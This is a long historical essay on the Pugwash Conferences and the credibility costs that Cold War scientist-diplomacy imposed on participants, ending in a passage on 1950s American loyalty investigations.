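# The Pugwash conferences and what Cold War scientist diplomacy cost its participants in credibility

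## What Pugwash was and why its credibility mattered

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs (Pugwash) are private international meetings at which scientists, and later also policy specialists, discuss nuclear weapons and other dangers of war. The first was held in July 1957 in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. For much of the Cold War, the conferences gave American, British and Soviet scientists a rare chance to discuss arms control outside official negotiations. Pugwash also issued public statements in favour of disarmament. In 1995 it shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, the British physicist who helped to found it and ran it until 1973. But many people distrusted it. *Article Review Forum No. 852*, a set of reviews by historians (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), notes that its harshest American critics called it a communist front. Soviet hawks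 suspected it of serving Western imperialism.

### From Castle Bravo to Nova Scotia

In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Pacific. The explosion was much larger than its designers had expected, and fallout, the radioactive debris of the blast, came down on a Japanese fishing boat in waters that were supposed to be safe. The crew fell ill with radiation sickness and one man died. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) treats the accident as the moment when the hydrogen bomb became a worldwide public concern. In the forum by Evangelista and colleagues, the historian John Krige objects to calling fallout a new problem, because radiation sickness had killed thousands of people after Hiroshima and Nagasaki and governments knew the danger well. His point is fair, but it doesn't refute the main claim, because Bravo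 changed what the public knew.

Rotblat had worked on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In *The Early Days of Pugwash*, Rotblat (2001) recalls studying the fallout from Bravo and deducing that the bomb had three stages (fission, fusion, then fission again), which explained why it released so much radioactivity. By his account, the American authorities were trying to conceal this. He took his findings to the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who broadcast a warning on BBC radio that December and then began collecting the signatures of eminent scientists. Albert Einstein signed shortly before he died. Russell wanted names from the left and the right, and the final eleven signatories, nine of them Nobel laureates, ranged from Russell, a staunch anti-communist, to the French communist physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie.

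Russell read the statement to a packed press conference in London on 9 July 1955. The Russell–Einstein Manifesto, as it became known, warned that the survival of the human species was in doubt, appealed to governments to settle their disputes peacefully, and asked scientists to meet in conference to discuss the danger. Such a meeting had only recently become possible, because Soviet and Western scientists had hardly any contact under Stalin, who died in 1953. Russell first planned to hold the conference in New Delhi in December 1956, but cancelled it after the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. The organisers then turned to the industrialist Cyrus Eaton, who had offered to pay for a meeting in his birthplace, Pugwash.

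Twenty-two scientists from ten countries attended the first meeting. *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, Pugwash's own history on the Nobel Prize site, lists seven Americans, three participants each from the Soviet Union and Japan, two each from Britain and Canada, and one each from Australia, Austria, China, France and Poland. About 70 per cent were physicists. They discussed the hazards of nuclear energy in war and peace, international control of it, and the responsibility of scientists. Rotblat writes that the organisers thought the meeting would probably break up in disagreement and had no plan for a second one. To their surprise, the participants broadly agreed, and they decided to carry on. They aimed to influence governments, keep a channel open among scientists, and educate the public.

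### How the organisation worked

Pugwash had no written constitution and no formal members. A "Pugwashite" was somebody who had attended at least one conference, and one invitation did not guarantee another. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, show that despite this informality, a Continuing Committee controlled the conferences. It decided where each one would meet, what it would discuss and whom to invite, often on a word-of-mouth recommendation from somebody already in the circle. The first committee had five members: Russell, Rotblat and the physicist Cecil Powell from Britain, the biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch from the United States, and the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn from the Soviet Union. In 1958 it grew to nine, three from each of these countries. From 1962 it reserved seats for Eastern Europe, Western Europe and either India or Japan.

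From 1958 the committee encouraged scientists to form national groups. The groups monitored nuclear developments in their own countries, reported to the committee every year and paid it an agreed sum. They had some independence, as long as they followed what the committee regarded as Pugwash principles.

To decide what sort of meeting to hold, Rotblat and Rabinowitch sent British and American scientists a questionnaire with three options: large gatherings that would address the world, smaller ones where scientists would clarify their own thinking, and still smaller ones on immediate political problems, aimed at governments. Few respondents wanted large gatherings, so the committee alternated between the other two, which in time became the annual conference and the specialist workshop. A conference usually lasted three to five days, with papers circulated in advance. Participants spoke for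 themselves, not for a government or institution, and followed the Chatham House rule, under which nobody may attribute a remark to its speaker outside the room. At the end the organisers published a statement of findings and recommendations.

The main dates, taken from Kraft and Sachse and from Kraft and colleagues, run as follows:

- 1957: First conference, in Nova Scotia. The Continuing Committee meets for the first time in December.
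- 1958: At the third conference, in Austria, participants issue the Vienna Declaration, a statement of principles.
- 1960: Conference in Moscow, after which officials in Washington and London take more interest.
- 1962: Tenth conference, in London, with 175 participants. Ten national groups now exist.
- 1973: Rotblat steps down as Secretary General, a post he had held since 1959.
- 1977: Twentieth anniversary conference, in Munich, with 223 participants from 47 countries.
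- 1991: Pugwash registers with the United Nations as a non-governmental organisation, having resisted the idea for decades.
- 1995: Nobel Peace Prize, jointly with Rotblat.

The Nobel Committee gave the prize for efforts to reduce the part that nuclear arms play in international politics and, in the longer run, to eliminate them. Supporters had nominated Pugwash twice in the 1960s without success. The award is good evidence of Pugwash's standing with a Norwegian committee after the Cold War, but much weaker evidence of how an American official regarded the organisation in 1960. Even in October 1995, the *Wall Street Journal* ran a hostile column about the prize.

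### A channel and a community

Political scientists now usually call what Pugwash did Track II dialogue, meaning unofficial talks between citizens of rival states on matters that their governments handle. When officials also take part, the usual term is Track 1.5. A Soviet physicist could try out an idea on an American colleague over dinner without committing his government to it. Each man could then describe the conversation to somebody in authority at home, and if both governments liked the idea, their diplomats could take it up. In 1967 Rotblat described Pugwash similarly, as an unofficial channel for airing ideas before governments adopted them. To encourage such conversations, the committee set aside small private rooms for impromptu talks and arranged a full programme of picnics, concerts and cocktail parties. Some participants thought that formal diplomacy was failing. Lev Artsimovich,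 a Soviet physicist who served for years on the Continuing Committee, later called it an "outdated chariot".

The concept of an epistemic community, which the political scientist Peter Haas published in 1992, describes another side of Pugwash. Kraft and Sachse summarise it as a professional network "with authoritative and policy-relevant expertise". Such a network has influence because officials need its knowledge and cannot easily check it. A minister who wants to know whether seismographs would detect a secret nuclear test has to rely on somebody who understands seismographs, and may well get that person's beliefs about arms control along with the answer.

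Kraft and Sachse think, with good reason, that Pugwash only partly fits this concept. Members of an epistemic community share many beliefs, and Pugwashites disagreed on fundamentals. The Japanese group rejected nuclear deterrence, the doctrine that the threat of retaliation prevents war, while American and Soviet participants took it as their starting point. Even the Soviet participants had not always done so. Matthew Evangelista, the political scientist who introduces the 2019 forum, points out that American scientists had to work hard to persuade them that limits on missile defences would make both sides safer. The conferences helped produce a shared belief on that question, which the scientists had lacked when they began talking.

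Emanuel Adler, writing in the same year as Haas, called Pugwash a kind of "switchboard" through which people established and maintained connections, an image he borrowed from earlier work by John Ruggie. It suits Pugwash better than the idea of a like-minded community, because people connected by a switchboard need to be willing to talk to each other but don't need to agree about anything.

### Credibility with whom?

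Whenever somebody questioned the good faith of Pugwash, its credibility was at stake. Credibility is a particular audience's readiness to believe a speaker and act on what they say. A speaker may therefore have a good deal of it with one audience and none with another, and the same act can raise it with one while lowering it with the other.

Four audiences mattered to Pugwash. Officials in Washington and allied capitals had to believe that conference reports contained something true about Soviet thinking, and that the Western scientists who brought them had not been deceived. Leaders in Moscow had to find the meetings worth sending some of their best scientists to. The Western public mattered because educating it was one of the three founding aims, and because a bad reputation lost Pugwash money, since American funders wary of association with it gave to less contentious causes. Fellow scientists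 mattered because Pugwash drew its participants from among them and had little to offer anyone if a country's leading physicists stayed away.

Pugwash asked all four to accept first that its scientists had technical knowledge relevant to disarmament, and second that scientists share a common language and can set aside national and political loyalties for the length of a discussion. Kraft and Sachse call the ideas behind the second claim indispensable myths. The leaders knew that nobody could fully live up to them, and participants postured along national lines at every conference, especially during crises. But the belief that scientists might behave otherwise helped bring participants together and persuade outsiders to take the results seriously. The second claim was also easier to attack than the first. Rotblat remembers that in 1950s America, critics branded anyone who sat down with Soviet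 scientists to discuss disarmament a communist or a fellow traveller, or naive if those labels were absurd, charges that had little to do with the scientists' knowledge of physics.

Pleasing the Soviet government could damage Pugwash's credibility in the West. In 1960 Moscow was planning to host a world congress on disarmament, and Alexander Topchiev, who led the Soviet group, asked the Continuing Committee to send Pugwash delegates. The congress had the same declared aim as Pugwash, and a few members were inclined to accept. Rotblat opposed the request because he regarded the congress as a propaganda exercise and thought that taking part "would discredit us in the West". His view prevailed. Afterwards, he writes, Topchiev took him aside and thanked him warmly for opposing it.

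The evidence for the private thanks is Rotblat's memory, four decades later, of a conversation that reflects well on him. If his account is accurate, the two audiences' interests were not entirely opposed. Topchiev was a Communist Party member carrying out an instruction, but he could still see that Pugwash was useful as a channel only while people in the West trusted it. A visible favour to Moscow would have undermined that trust and, with it, Pugwash's value to Moscow.

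### What the record allows

Stories of this kind are hard to check. Rubinson's *Pugwash literature review* (2019) lists three obstacles to research: the conferences were private, the organisation's structure was complicated, and there is no institutional archive. Most of the surviving papers are those of individuals. Rotblat kept the records at his house in north London, where, according to Cambridge University Library, they were found in every room, many of them in considerable disorder. They now fill 627 boxes. Rabinowitch's minutes, letters and accounts are at the University at Albany in New York, in the collection *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, 1957-1972*.

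Published material on Pugwash is plentiful. British Pugwash's *Learning to think in new ways* counts more than 400 conferences, symposia and workshops since 1957, which produced many books, proceedings and reports. But the organisers feared espionage and valued discretion, so they preferred to settle sensitive business in person or by telephone. The minutes of the Continuing Committee are often little more than a list of agenda items, and many government files on nuclear policy remain classified. Sources also disagree on simple facts. Rotblat, who chaired the 1955 press conference, places it in Caxton Hall, while Kraft and Sachse place it in the Guildhall. Kraft and Sachse also count four Soviet scientists at the first conference, while Pugwash's own history counts three.

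For a long time, the people who had run Pugwash also wrote its history. Rotblat published histories of the conferences in 1962, 1967 and 1972. Archival research began in earnest only in the late 1990s, most notably with Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999), which draws on the files of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry in Moscow. The collections that Kraft and her colleagues edited in 2018 and 2020 added studies of individual countries. The old argument about the merits of the cause continues. Mark Kramer, who edits the journal that published the 2018 collection, devoted a third of his introductory note to criticising the goal of a world without nuclear weapons, and Pugwash for pursuing it.

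Because of these gaps, the costs of Pugwash to its participants may be easier to document than the benefits. Distrust tends to produce security files, committee reports and newspaper columns, whereas a useful informal conversation may have left no record. Published accounts of the benefits often come from people with a reason to remember them favourably. The newer research also concentrates on the 1950s and 1960s, so there are fewer archival studies to compare with participants' own accounts of the 1970s and 1980s.

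## Broker and advocate in one organisation: private sessions and public statements

Pugwash passed ideas between governments in private and argued for disarmament in public. People who carry messages between hostile governments usually keep their opinions to themselves, so Pugwash's public arguments may have harmed its private talks.

### Go-betweens, brokers and advocates

A go-between carries proposals and information between governments that don't talk freely to each other. The American magazine editor Norman Cousins did this for President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev from October 1962 to August 1963, and Kraft and Sachse mention him as an example of unofficial diplomacy. A go-between must understand a message well enough to deliver it accurately, but doesn't need an opinion about it.

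An advocate argues for a particular policy, whereas an honest broker sets out the options and leaves the choice to others. The political scientist Roger Pielke gave "honest broker" this meaning in *The Honest Broker* (2007), which sorts scientists who deal with policy into four types. Suppose a government in 1958 was deciding what to do about nuclear tests. Pielke's "pure scientist" would only publish his measurements of fallout. His "science arbiter" would answer factual questions from officials, such as how small an explosion a seismograph can detect. The honest broker would describe several policies, perhaps continuing the tests, limiting their size or stopping them, with the likely drawbacks and risks of each. The "issue advocate" would urge the government to stop testing.

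Pielke accepts advocacy but objects to what he calls stealth issue advocacy, in which a scientist presents a political preference as though it followed from the science. He also thinks that brokering usually takes a group of people with different views, because one person seldom knows or fairly represents all the options. His scheme describes scientists advising decision-makers and does not include the go-between who helps rival governments reach each other.

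The physicist Klaus Gottstein and the lawyer Nele Matz come close to Pielke's rule in *Political problems facing governments in using scientific advice* (2007), which discusses Pugwash directly. They hold that advisers should explain the options and their risks, because deciding what to do is a political matter. Gottstein gives the example of a research reactor near Munich, which the Bavarian government wanted and the German federal government opposed. The scientists advising the two governments agreed on almost all the technical points but disagreed about whether a small risk was acceptable. But Gottstein and Matz also think that scientists have a duty to speak up when governments overlook a danger, and that the public may have to be convinced that politicians should follow scientific advice. This is advocacy, and Pugwash probably could not have been founded without some of it.

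Pugwash's three founding aims called for more than one of these roles. Keeping a channel open among scientists is a go-between's work. Educating the public can be neutral, as in a lecture on what fallout does to the body, but Pugwash's statements also contained recommendations. Influencing governments could involve any of the roles. *Pugwash Movement (The)*, a reference entry, describes this aim more mildly as informing governments of the consequences of scientific developments, which an arbiter could do, but the founders wanted more than that. The programme that the first conference agreed for later meetings included "the ending of the arms race" (Rotblat 1998, *Bertrand Russell and the Pugwash Movement*). An organisation with that programme can be a go-between and an advocate, but it can't easily be an honest broker on the arms race, because it has already rejected one of the main options.

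### Does advocacy spoil a go-between?

The argument that the roles conflict has three premises:

1. A go-between needs the trust of both governments.
2. Arguing in public for a policy reveals a preference.
3. A revealed preference lowers trust among those whom the policy would disfavour.

If all three are true, public advocacy makes somebody a worse go-between. Each needs some qualification.

Officials need to believe that a go-between will report accurately and keep quiet about what he hears, but they can believe this about a man with strong opinions. Cousins had helped to found SANE, an American group that campaigned against nuclear testing, and he carried messages about a test ban. But both leaders wanted some kind of agreement by then, so his case doesn't show that an advocate can serve two governments that disagree about the goal.

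Pugwash also did not need individuals whom both governments trusted. In the chain from a Soviet official through two physicists to somebody in Washington, the two people in each exchange had only to trust each other. The Western end was often the difficult part. Kraft and Sachse describe Rotblat and Rabinowitch as political outsiders in their own countries, who relied on better-connected colleagues to reach people in government. The organisers themselves needed both governments to believe only that attending would not embarrass them.

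Advocacy reveals a preference almost by definition, but it may reveal little that is new. An official who knew that a physicist had gone to a Pugwash conference already knew that the physicist worried about nuclear war and thought it worth talking to Soviet scientists. Everyone at the conference openly shared the aim of preventing nuclear war, which favoured neither superpower. This is a good defence of advocacy as long as the aim stays general, but it is weaker when a statement recommends something that one government wants and the other resists.

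Kraft and Sachse note that Pugwash's leaders were careful with the word "peace" in the 1950s because many people in the West regarded it as a slogan of Soviet propaganda. The leaders didn't always avoid it. In a letter to scientists on behalf of the Continuing Committee, Russell (1959) hoped for "common activities on behalf of peace".

Scientists would have faced attacks even if they had avoided policy altogether. Rotblat recalls that Lord Cherwell, Churchill's wartime scientific adviser, attacked him viciously in the House of Lords for claiming that even small doses of radiation carry a risk of cancer. The claim was about biology, but it was controversial because, if true, it made nuclear testing harder to defend.

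How much a go-between's known preference reduces trust in him depends partly on the message he brings, as a made-up example shows. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Moscow would accept a proposal. A neutral go-between would report that Moscow is willing 80 per cent of the time when it is, and 10 per cent of the time when it isn't. A favourable report from him should raise the official's estimate to about 77 per cent. An enthusiast for arms control might report that Moscow is willing 95 per cent of the time when it is, and 50 per cent of the time when it isn't. His favourable report should raise the estimate only to about 45 per cent. But if the enthusiast reports that Moscow is unwilling, the estimate should fall to about 4 per cent, compared with 9 per cent after the same report from the neutral go-between.

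An advocate's good news is therefore less credible than a neutral person's, and his bad news is more credible. This is awkward for an organisation like Pugwash, because governments mostly want a go-between to find out whether the other side might agree to something. The official can reduce the problem by checking the report against another source, or by learning over several years how reliable the advocate is.

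Some people, however, trusted Pugwashites because they cared. Rotblat attributes the organisation's survival largely to the trust and friendship that grew among participants, who had often known each other's scientific work before they met. He also quotes Solly Zuckerman, a scientific adviser to the British government during the test-ban negotiations, who said nearly 30 years later that "the pressure brought to bear by Pugwash" had helped to push the negotiators along. Zuckerman was a government insider who welcomed Pugwash's advocacy, but he had taken part in Pugwash and seems to have wanted the treaty. An official who believed that more tests made the West safer had no reason to find the scientists' concern reassuring.

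Acting as both broker and advocate therefore reduced Pugwash's credibility, and the loss would have been largest among the officials who were hardest to persuade. This doesn't prove that one organisation can't do both jobs.

### Experiments on advocacy and trust

Researchers have tested whether advocacy lowers scientists' credibility, but not for scientists who act as go-betweens. In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, John Kotcher and colleagues (2017) showed 1,235 Americans a short biography of a fictional climate scientist and one of six Facebook posts by him. In some posts he reported a finding or described risks. In others he called for action on climate change in general, for limits on carbon dioxide from coal-fired power stations, or for more nuclear power stations. Only the call for nuclear power significantly reduced his credibility. Respondents apparently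 objected to that particular policy rather than to a scientist recommending one.

Open support for a politician had a much clearer effect in an experiment by Floyd Jiuyun Zhang (2023), *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*. Zhang told a random part of a sample of 4,260 Americans that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden in the 2020 presidential election, then measured trust in the journal. Trust fell sharply among Donald Trump's supporters, who also became much less likely to ask for *Nature*'s articles on vaccine effectiveness when offered them. Their trust in scientists in general fell somewhat too. Among Biden's supporters, any gain in trust was small and mostly indistinguishable from zero.

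*Politicized Scientists* (2024), by Eleonora Alabrese, Francesco Capozza and Prashant Garg, supports the same conclusion. They asked Americans to rate the credibility of invented academics whose social media posts ranged from strongly left-wing through neutral to strongly right-wing. Credibility fell as the posts became more political in either direction, especially among respondents who held the opposite views.

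Opinion surveys are more encouraging for scientists who engage in policy. Viktoria Cologna and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, surveyed 71,922 people and found that in most countries most people trust scientists and want them to take a larger part in policymaking. About half thought that scientists should actively advocate particular policies. Because the study was not an experiment, it can't show how people's trust changes when a scientist advocates a policy they dislike.

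Together these studies suggest that scientists lose less credibility with an audience for advocating a policy than for appearing to side with that audience's opponents. A worried parent in 1958 would take a call to stop nuclear tests as a recommendation about health, but a committed anti-communist might take it as support for Moscow.

None of this evidence is about officials, and there are several reasons not to extend it to them. The respondents rated strangers after reading a few lines. An official who received a report from a Pugwash conference might have known the scientist for years, and could compare the report with intelligence and diplomatic telegrams. The experimenters asked whether people believed a scientist about science, not about Soviet intentions. Officials also have careers to protect. An official may trust a scientist completely but refuse to meet him because a newspaper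 or a senator would make trouble, or may think him biased but meet him anyway because nobody else has been to Moscow that year. An average over thousands of citizens would not show any of this, so the private letters and files of a few dozen people are better evidence, despite their gaps.

### Private talks, public statements

Pugwash's founders disagreed about how much public campaigning they wanted. When the Continuing Committee debated three possible kinds of meeting in December 1957, Russell favoured large public gatherings. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project and attended as a guest, argued vehemently for the smallest kind, aimed at governments. Szilard's view won by a small majority in what Rotblat says was the only vote in the committee's history. Rotblat writes that Russell later accepted the decision as wise. But the question was still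 open in March 1959, when the committee sent a questionnaire to many thousands of scientists. The first of the five activities it invited them to consider was "large open meetings directed at influencing world opinion".

The format that emerged was meant to keep the go-between's work separate from the advocate's. Circulating the papers in advance left the sessions free for discussion. Under the Chatham House rule a physicist could concede a point without it appearing in the newspapers, and two or three people could talk privately in the small side rooms. Journalists could not attend the first two conferences. Rotblat explains that the purpose was frankness, not secrecy, because original ideas often seem half-baked at first and people would not have risked them in front of the press.

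These rules kept the discussions from the public but not from governments. According to Pugwash's own history on the Nobel Prize site, ideas from the meetings tended to reach policy-makers quickly because many participants advised governments or had held office. The non-attribution rule allowed an American to tell the State Department what "a senior Soviet physicist" had said, and in such a small field a well-informed official could probably guess the name.

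The leaders also separated the roles by type of meeting. A workshop or symposium usually had 25 to 30 people, few enough to sit around one table, and they did not have to reach agreement or recommend anything. The annual conference grew to 150 or 200 people. Its working groups met in private, while its plenary sessions were generally open to the press. A public statement followed, which gave the points participants had agreed on without revealing who had resisted them or what they had said.

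Pugwash could not fully separate brokering from advocacy, because the same people did both in the same week. During a private discussion, a participant who knew a statement was coming had to think about what he would be willing to endorse at the end. Any concession he made over dinner might turn up in a draft on the last day.

It also mattered a great deal whose name a statement appeared in. According to its heading, the Pugwash Conference's *Statement of International Meeting of Scientists at Pugwash, Canada* (1957) was "unanimously adopted" by the scientists listed below. Szilard attended the meeting but is not listed. Rotblat explains that Szilard traditionally abstained from public statements, although he helped to write them. John Foster, whom Cyrus Eaton had invited, also abstained, so the statement was unanimous only among the scientists listed, not among everyone who attended.

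By the 1990s, only the Pugwash Council, the enlarged successor to the Continuing Committee, had authority to speak for Pugwash, and it issued a summary and recommendations after each annual conference. Officials and government advisers could therefore attend without putting their names to anything. But the Council's statements were evidence only of its own views, whereas the names of Soviet and American physicists under the 1957 text had given readers some evidence that those physicists agreed.

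The problem of who spoke for Pugwash became acute with Eaton, who had paid for the early conferences. At the 1959 conference on biological and chemical warfare he insisted on rewording the public statement, and he wanted much more publicity for Pugwash than the scientists did. He was also campaigning on his own account for better relations with the Soviet Union and the recognition of communist China. The American members of the Continuing Committee feared that people would take his opinions for theirs, and published a letter saying that he had been a generous host but that his political activities made further cooperation impossible. Rotblat dates the letter to September 1959. Sachse (2020), in *Patronage Impossible*, places it in the October 1960 issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which is probably right, since she cites the journal and Rotblat was writing from memory. The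 Americans also wanted to drop the name Pugwash, which was Eaton's birthplace. They proposed COSWA, for Conferences on Science and World Affairs, and then, as a compromise, P-COSWA with a silent P, but the rest of the committee preferred Pugwash.

The Amaldi Conferences bring together delegates from academies of science to discuss much the same subjects as Pugwash. Gottstein and Matz report that these meetings put less emphasis on public statements because their main purpose is to keep independent experts well informed. The organisers make the proceedings available to ministries and parliamentary committees, at least in Germany. Yet Gottstein and Matz, writing for one of these conferences, still see room for improvement in getting the information to people who could use it, so making fewer public statements evidently does not guarantee that governments will listen.

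### The Vienna Declaration

The best-known statement from the early years is the Vienna Declaration of September 1958. Seventy participants from 20 countries met at Kitzbühel, an Austrian resort, from 14 to 19 September, then travelled to Vienna to announce what they had agreed.

Rabinowitch and Rotblat were closely involved in drafting the Declaration, which went through several versions in a process Kraft and Sachse describe as painstaking. At the first conference, a committee on the responsibilities of scientists had summed up its conclusions in 11 points of common belief, and *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell* notes that these became the basis of the Declaration. The final text was six pages long, with seven sections on the need to end all wars, the arms race, the effects of a nuclear war, the hazards of testing, scientific cooperation, technology, and the responsibilities of scientists.

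Russell recalls that the participants at Kitzbühel accepted the Declaration with one abstention. They made it public on the morning of 20 September in a ceremony at the Austrian Academy of Sciences. The President of Austria opened the ceremony, and Russell spoke. After lunch with the President, ten participants addressed 10,000 people at the Stadthalle, a public hall. Russell could not go, and he doesn't say whether anybody read out the Declaration there.

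Neither Russell nor Rotblat names the person who abstained. Given his habits, Szilard is the obvious candidate. The printed version describes the Declaration as "adopted by the participants" and lists their names by country, including Szilard's. If he did abstain, thousands of scientists who received the text the following spring would have been misled about his position. In his covering letter, Russell cited the list as proof that the organisers had tried to balance the participants politically as well as nationally. The Americans, for instance, included Linus Pauling, a chemist and famous opponent of nuclear testing, and Eugene Wigner, a physicist and firm anti-communist.

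The text moves between several of Pielke's roles from sentence to sentence. On the verification of disarmament, the participants mostly wrote as arbiters. They judged that a network of detecting stations could monitor a halt to bomb tests, as experts from East and West had just agreed at a conference in Geneva. Checking that nobody was producing new weapons would be harder, and accounting fully for existing weapons would be very difficult. Large stockpiles, they wrote, had made completely reliable control of far-reaching disarmament "extremely difficult, perhaps impossible". An enthusiast for disarmament had every reason to omit that last judgement, so including it should have raised the scientists' credibility with a sceptical official.

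In the section on testing, the participants moved from fact to policy within a few lines. They accepted a United Nations committee's conclusion that fallout from tests would cause a significant number of deaths. They acknowledged that part of this estimate assumed that even the smallest dose of radiation can cause leukaemia and bone cancer, which was "not shared by all authorities in the field". Because of this uncertainty, they recommended "a prudent acceptance of the most pessimistic assumption". How cautious to be about an uncertain risk is a question of values. The participants stated the scientific dispute openly before giving their preference, so this was not stealth advocacy, although a hurried reader might easily have mistaken the recommendation for a finding.

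Elsewhere they were plainly advocates. They hoped "most earnestly" for an international agreement to stop all nuclear tests under an effective system of control. This did not obviously favour either superpower, because the American, Soviet and British governments had all approved the Geneva experts' report. The participants also attributed the arms race to distrust between states, without saying which state was more to blame. A text that 70 people from 20 countries could accept was likely to be even-handed and rather general. They called for the elimination of all wars, including small ones, but the sections on war and the arms race do not address whether the threat of retaliation was keeping the peace in the meantime.

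Balanced wording did not ensure that a statement was received equally well on both sides. According to Russell, the Soviet Academy of Sciences formally endorsed the 1957 statement and the Chinese welcomed it warmly, while in the West it received less publicity, and more slowly. A suspicious American reader could take the Soviet endorsement as evidence against the text, regardless of its content. The Soviet press could also use such documents for its own purposes.

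Pugwash then treated the Declaration as more than the report of one meeting. Scientists were asked in the 1959 questionnaire whether they approved of it and considered it a proper basis for future international activities. Russell, following Rotblat, called it the "credo" of the movement. A credo helps to hold a scattered organisation together, but governments can also see from it which beliefs the go-betweens hold.

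### Disarmament and arms control

The participants disagreed about what the credo required. Some, including the Japanese group, wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. Others, including most of the Americans and, later, the Soviet participants, wanted arms control, which means limiting weapons or agreeing rules about them to make war less likely. They accepted deterrence, at least for the time being.

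Ruth Adams, who helped to run the first conference and was twice editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, saw this disagreement up close. In an interview in *The impact of Pugwash* (Spencer, 1996), she denied that Pugwashites in general were "peaceniks", though she thought Rotblat was one. She said many of them adopted the language of the Cold War to find a way out of it. In her view, arms control made nuclear weapons "more acceptable because they could be controlled a bit", rather than repudiating them.

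For abolitionists, this was a drawback of seeking credibility with governments. To influence official negotiators, Pugwash had to discuss what they were negotiating, such as numbers of weapons. Adams thought this had been right at the beginning, because probably nobody would have listened otherwise. But she thought the negotiations then developed a culture of their own, which people who wanted real disarmament found unsatisfactory. An organisation can lose the trust of its more radical supporters by becoming respectable, and some of Pugwash's participants were very radical.

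Vocabulary showed which camp somebody belonged to. In the published interview, Adams recalls that anyone in the West who spoke of "general and complete disarmament" was "a tool of the communists", and that Szilard avoided the phrase when he founded the Council for a Livable World, an American lobbying group, to keep his credibility with arms controllers. In the fuller transcript, Spencer's *Interview with Ruth Adams*, however, Adams could not remember the whole phrase, and it was Spencer who suggested that Szilard wanted to keep his credibility. Adams replied, "That's right."

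It is still plausible that Szilard avoided the phrase "general and complete disarmament", which had become closely associated with Khrushchev after he proposed it at the United Nations in 1959. In September 1961 the American government also accepted it as a long-term goal, in a joint statement with the Soviet Union. If Szilard was still avoiding the phrase when he founded his council in 1962, the government's endorsement had not made it safe for a private citizen to use.

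### Russell, Pauling and Szilard

In the early 1960s the Continuing Committee came to regard three of Pugwash's most famous participants, Russell, Pauling and Szilard, as troublesome. Relations became strained, and each man took less part in the conferences. This comes from a footnote by Kraft and Sachse, who add only that the reasons differed. Rotblat's recollections give a good deal of detail about Russell, some about Szilard, and very little about Pauling.

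Russell's difficulty began with the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), a British mass movement. At its founding meeting in January 1958, he became president and Rotblat joined the executive committee. In what Rotblat calls a serious conversation soon afterwards, Russell felt that CND and Pugwash might sometimes pursue their objectives in different directions, and that it would be wasteful for both men to be active in both organisations. Rotblat resigned from CND's executive after about a month to concentrate on Pugwash.

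This was a sensible but incomplete answer to the conflict of roles. One organisation would march and the other would talk to governments, but Russell remained chairman of the Continuing Committee while he led CND. He later joined the Direct Action Committee and the Committee of 100, which organised civil disobedience. His name headed Pugwash's letters, and he was also Britain's best-known anti-nuclear protester. Evangelista and colleagues cite his position in CND as one reason why Pugwash had trouble from the outset separating its experts from its activists.

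Russell knew that his reputation had become a liability. Before the 1962 London conference he warned friends that the audience might hiss him. Instead, the audience gave him a standing ovation. He was told that only Lord Hailsham, the minister for science, stayed in his seat, "weighed down by office". Hailsham may have liked Russell personally, as Russell believed, but a minister could not be seen applauding him. It was the last Pugwash conference Russell attended.

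In his last decade Russell relied heavily on his secretary, Ralph Schoenman, who often acted in his name without telling him. Rotblat came to believe that an agent planted by the CIA could not have damaged Russell's credibility more than Schoenman did. He travelled to Russell's house in Wales to say so in front of Schoenman, who stormed out. Rotblat still describes a lasting friendship with Russell. He reported to him after each conference and often consulted him about plans.

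His account is kinder than the footnote by Kraft and Sachse. He attributes Russell's absence mostly to a lack of time and says nothing about the committee finding its chairman troublesome. He was speaking in a lecture series named after Russell, and a journal devoted to Russell then published the lecture, so he had reasons to be tactful. Both accounts may be true, since the committee could have been fond of Russell and still relieved that he no longer came.

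There is little evidence of why Pauling's relations with the committee were strained. The committee may have wanted to protect its reputation in Washington, where his petition against nuclear testing and his passport troubles had already made him notorious, but personal disagreements could explain the strain equally well.

Szilard is the hardest of the three to fit into a simple conflict between advocates and go-betweens. He had won the argument for small private meetings and kept his name off public statements, so he seemed an ideal Pugwash diplomat. But he preferred to act alone. In October 1960 he arranged his own meeting with Khrushchev in New York, and he later set up his own lobby. If the committee was annoyed because he acted independently, it was not objecting to advocacy itself. Eaton, Russell and Szilard all did things on their own initiative that outsiders might attribute to Pugwash,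 and the committee could not control what they did or said.

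## Loyalty investigations and passport denials in 1950s America

An American scientist invited to Pugwash in 1957 had to consider how federal investigators might view the trip. For ten years, federal officials had investigated the politics of people who worked for the government, handled its secrets or wanted to go abroad, treating friendships, donations and memberships as evidence. The historian Jessica Wang reconstructed much of this in *American Science in an Age of Anxiety* (1999), partly from FBI records she obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Kraft and colleagues quote her description of the "uneasy, ambivalent cultural space" that scientists occupied in the Cold War.

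### How politics became a security question

President Harry Truman signed *Executive Order 9835* on 21 March 1947. It required a loyalty investigation of everyone entering a civilian job in the executive branch. Investigators consulted the files of the FBI, military intelligence and local police, and made inquiries with schools and former employers. The programme affected more than two million employees, according to the encyclopedia entry *Executive Orders 9835 and 10450 (1947, 1953)*.

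An employee accused of disloyalty could bring a lawyer and witnesses to a hearing before at least three officials from his own department. But the department told him only as much about the charges as it thought security allowed, and the FBI could withhold informants' names even from the department. If the board recommended dismissal, he could appeal to the head of the department and then to a Loyalty Review Board, which could only give advice.

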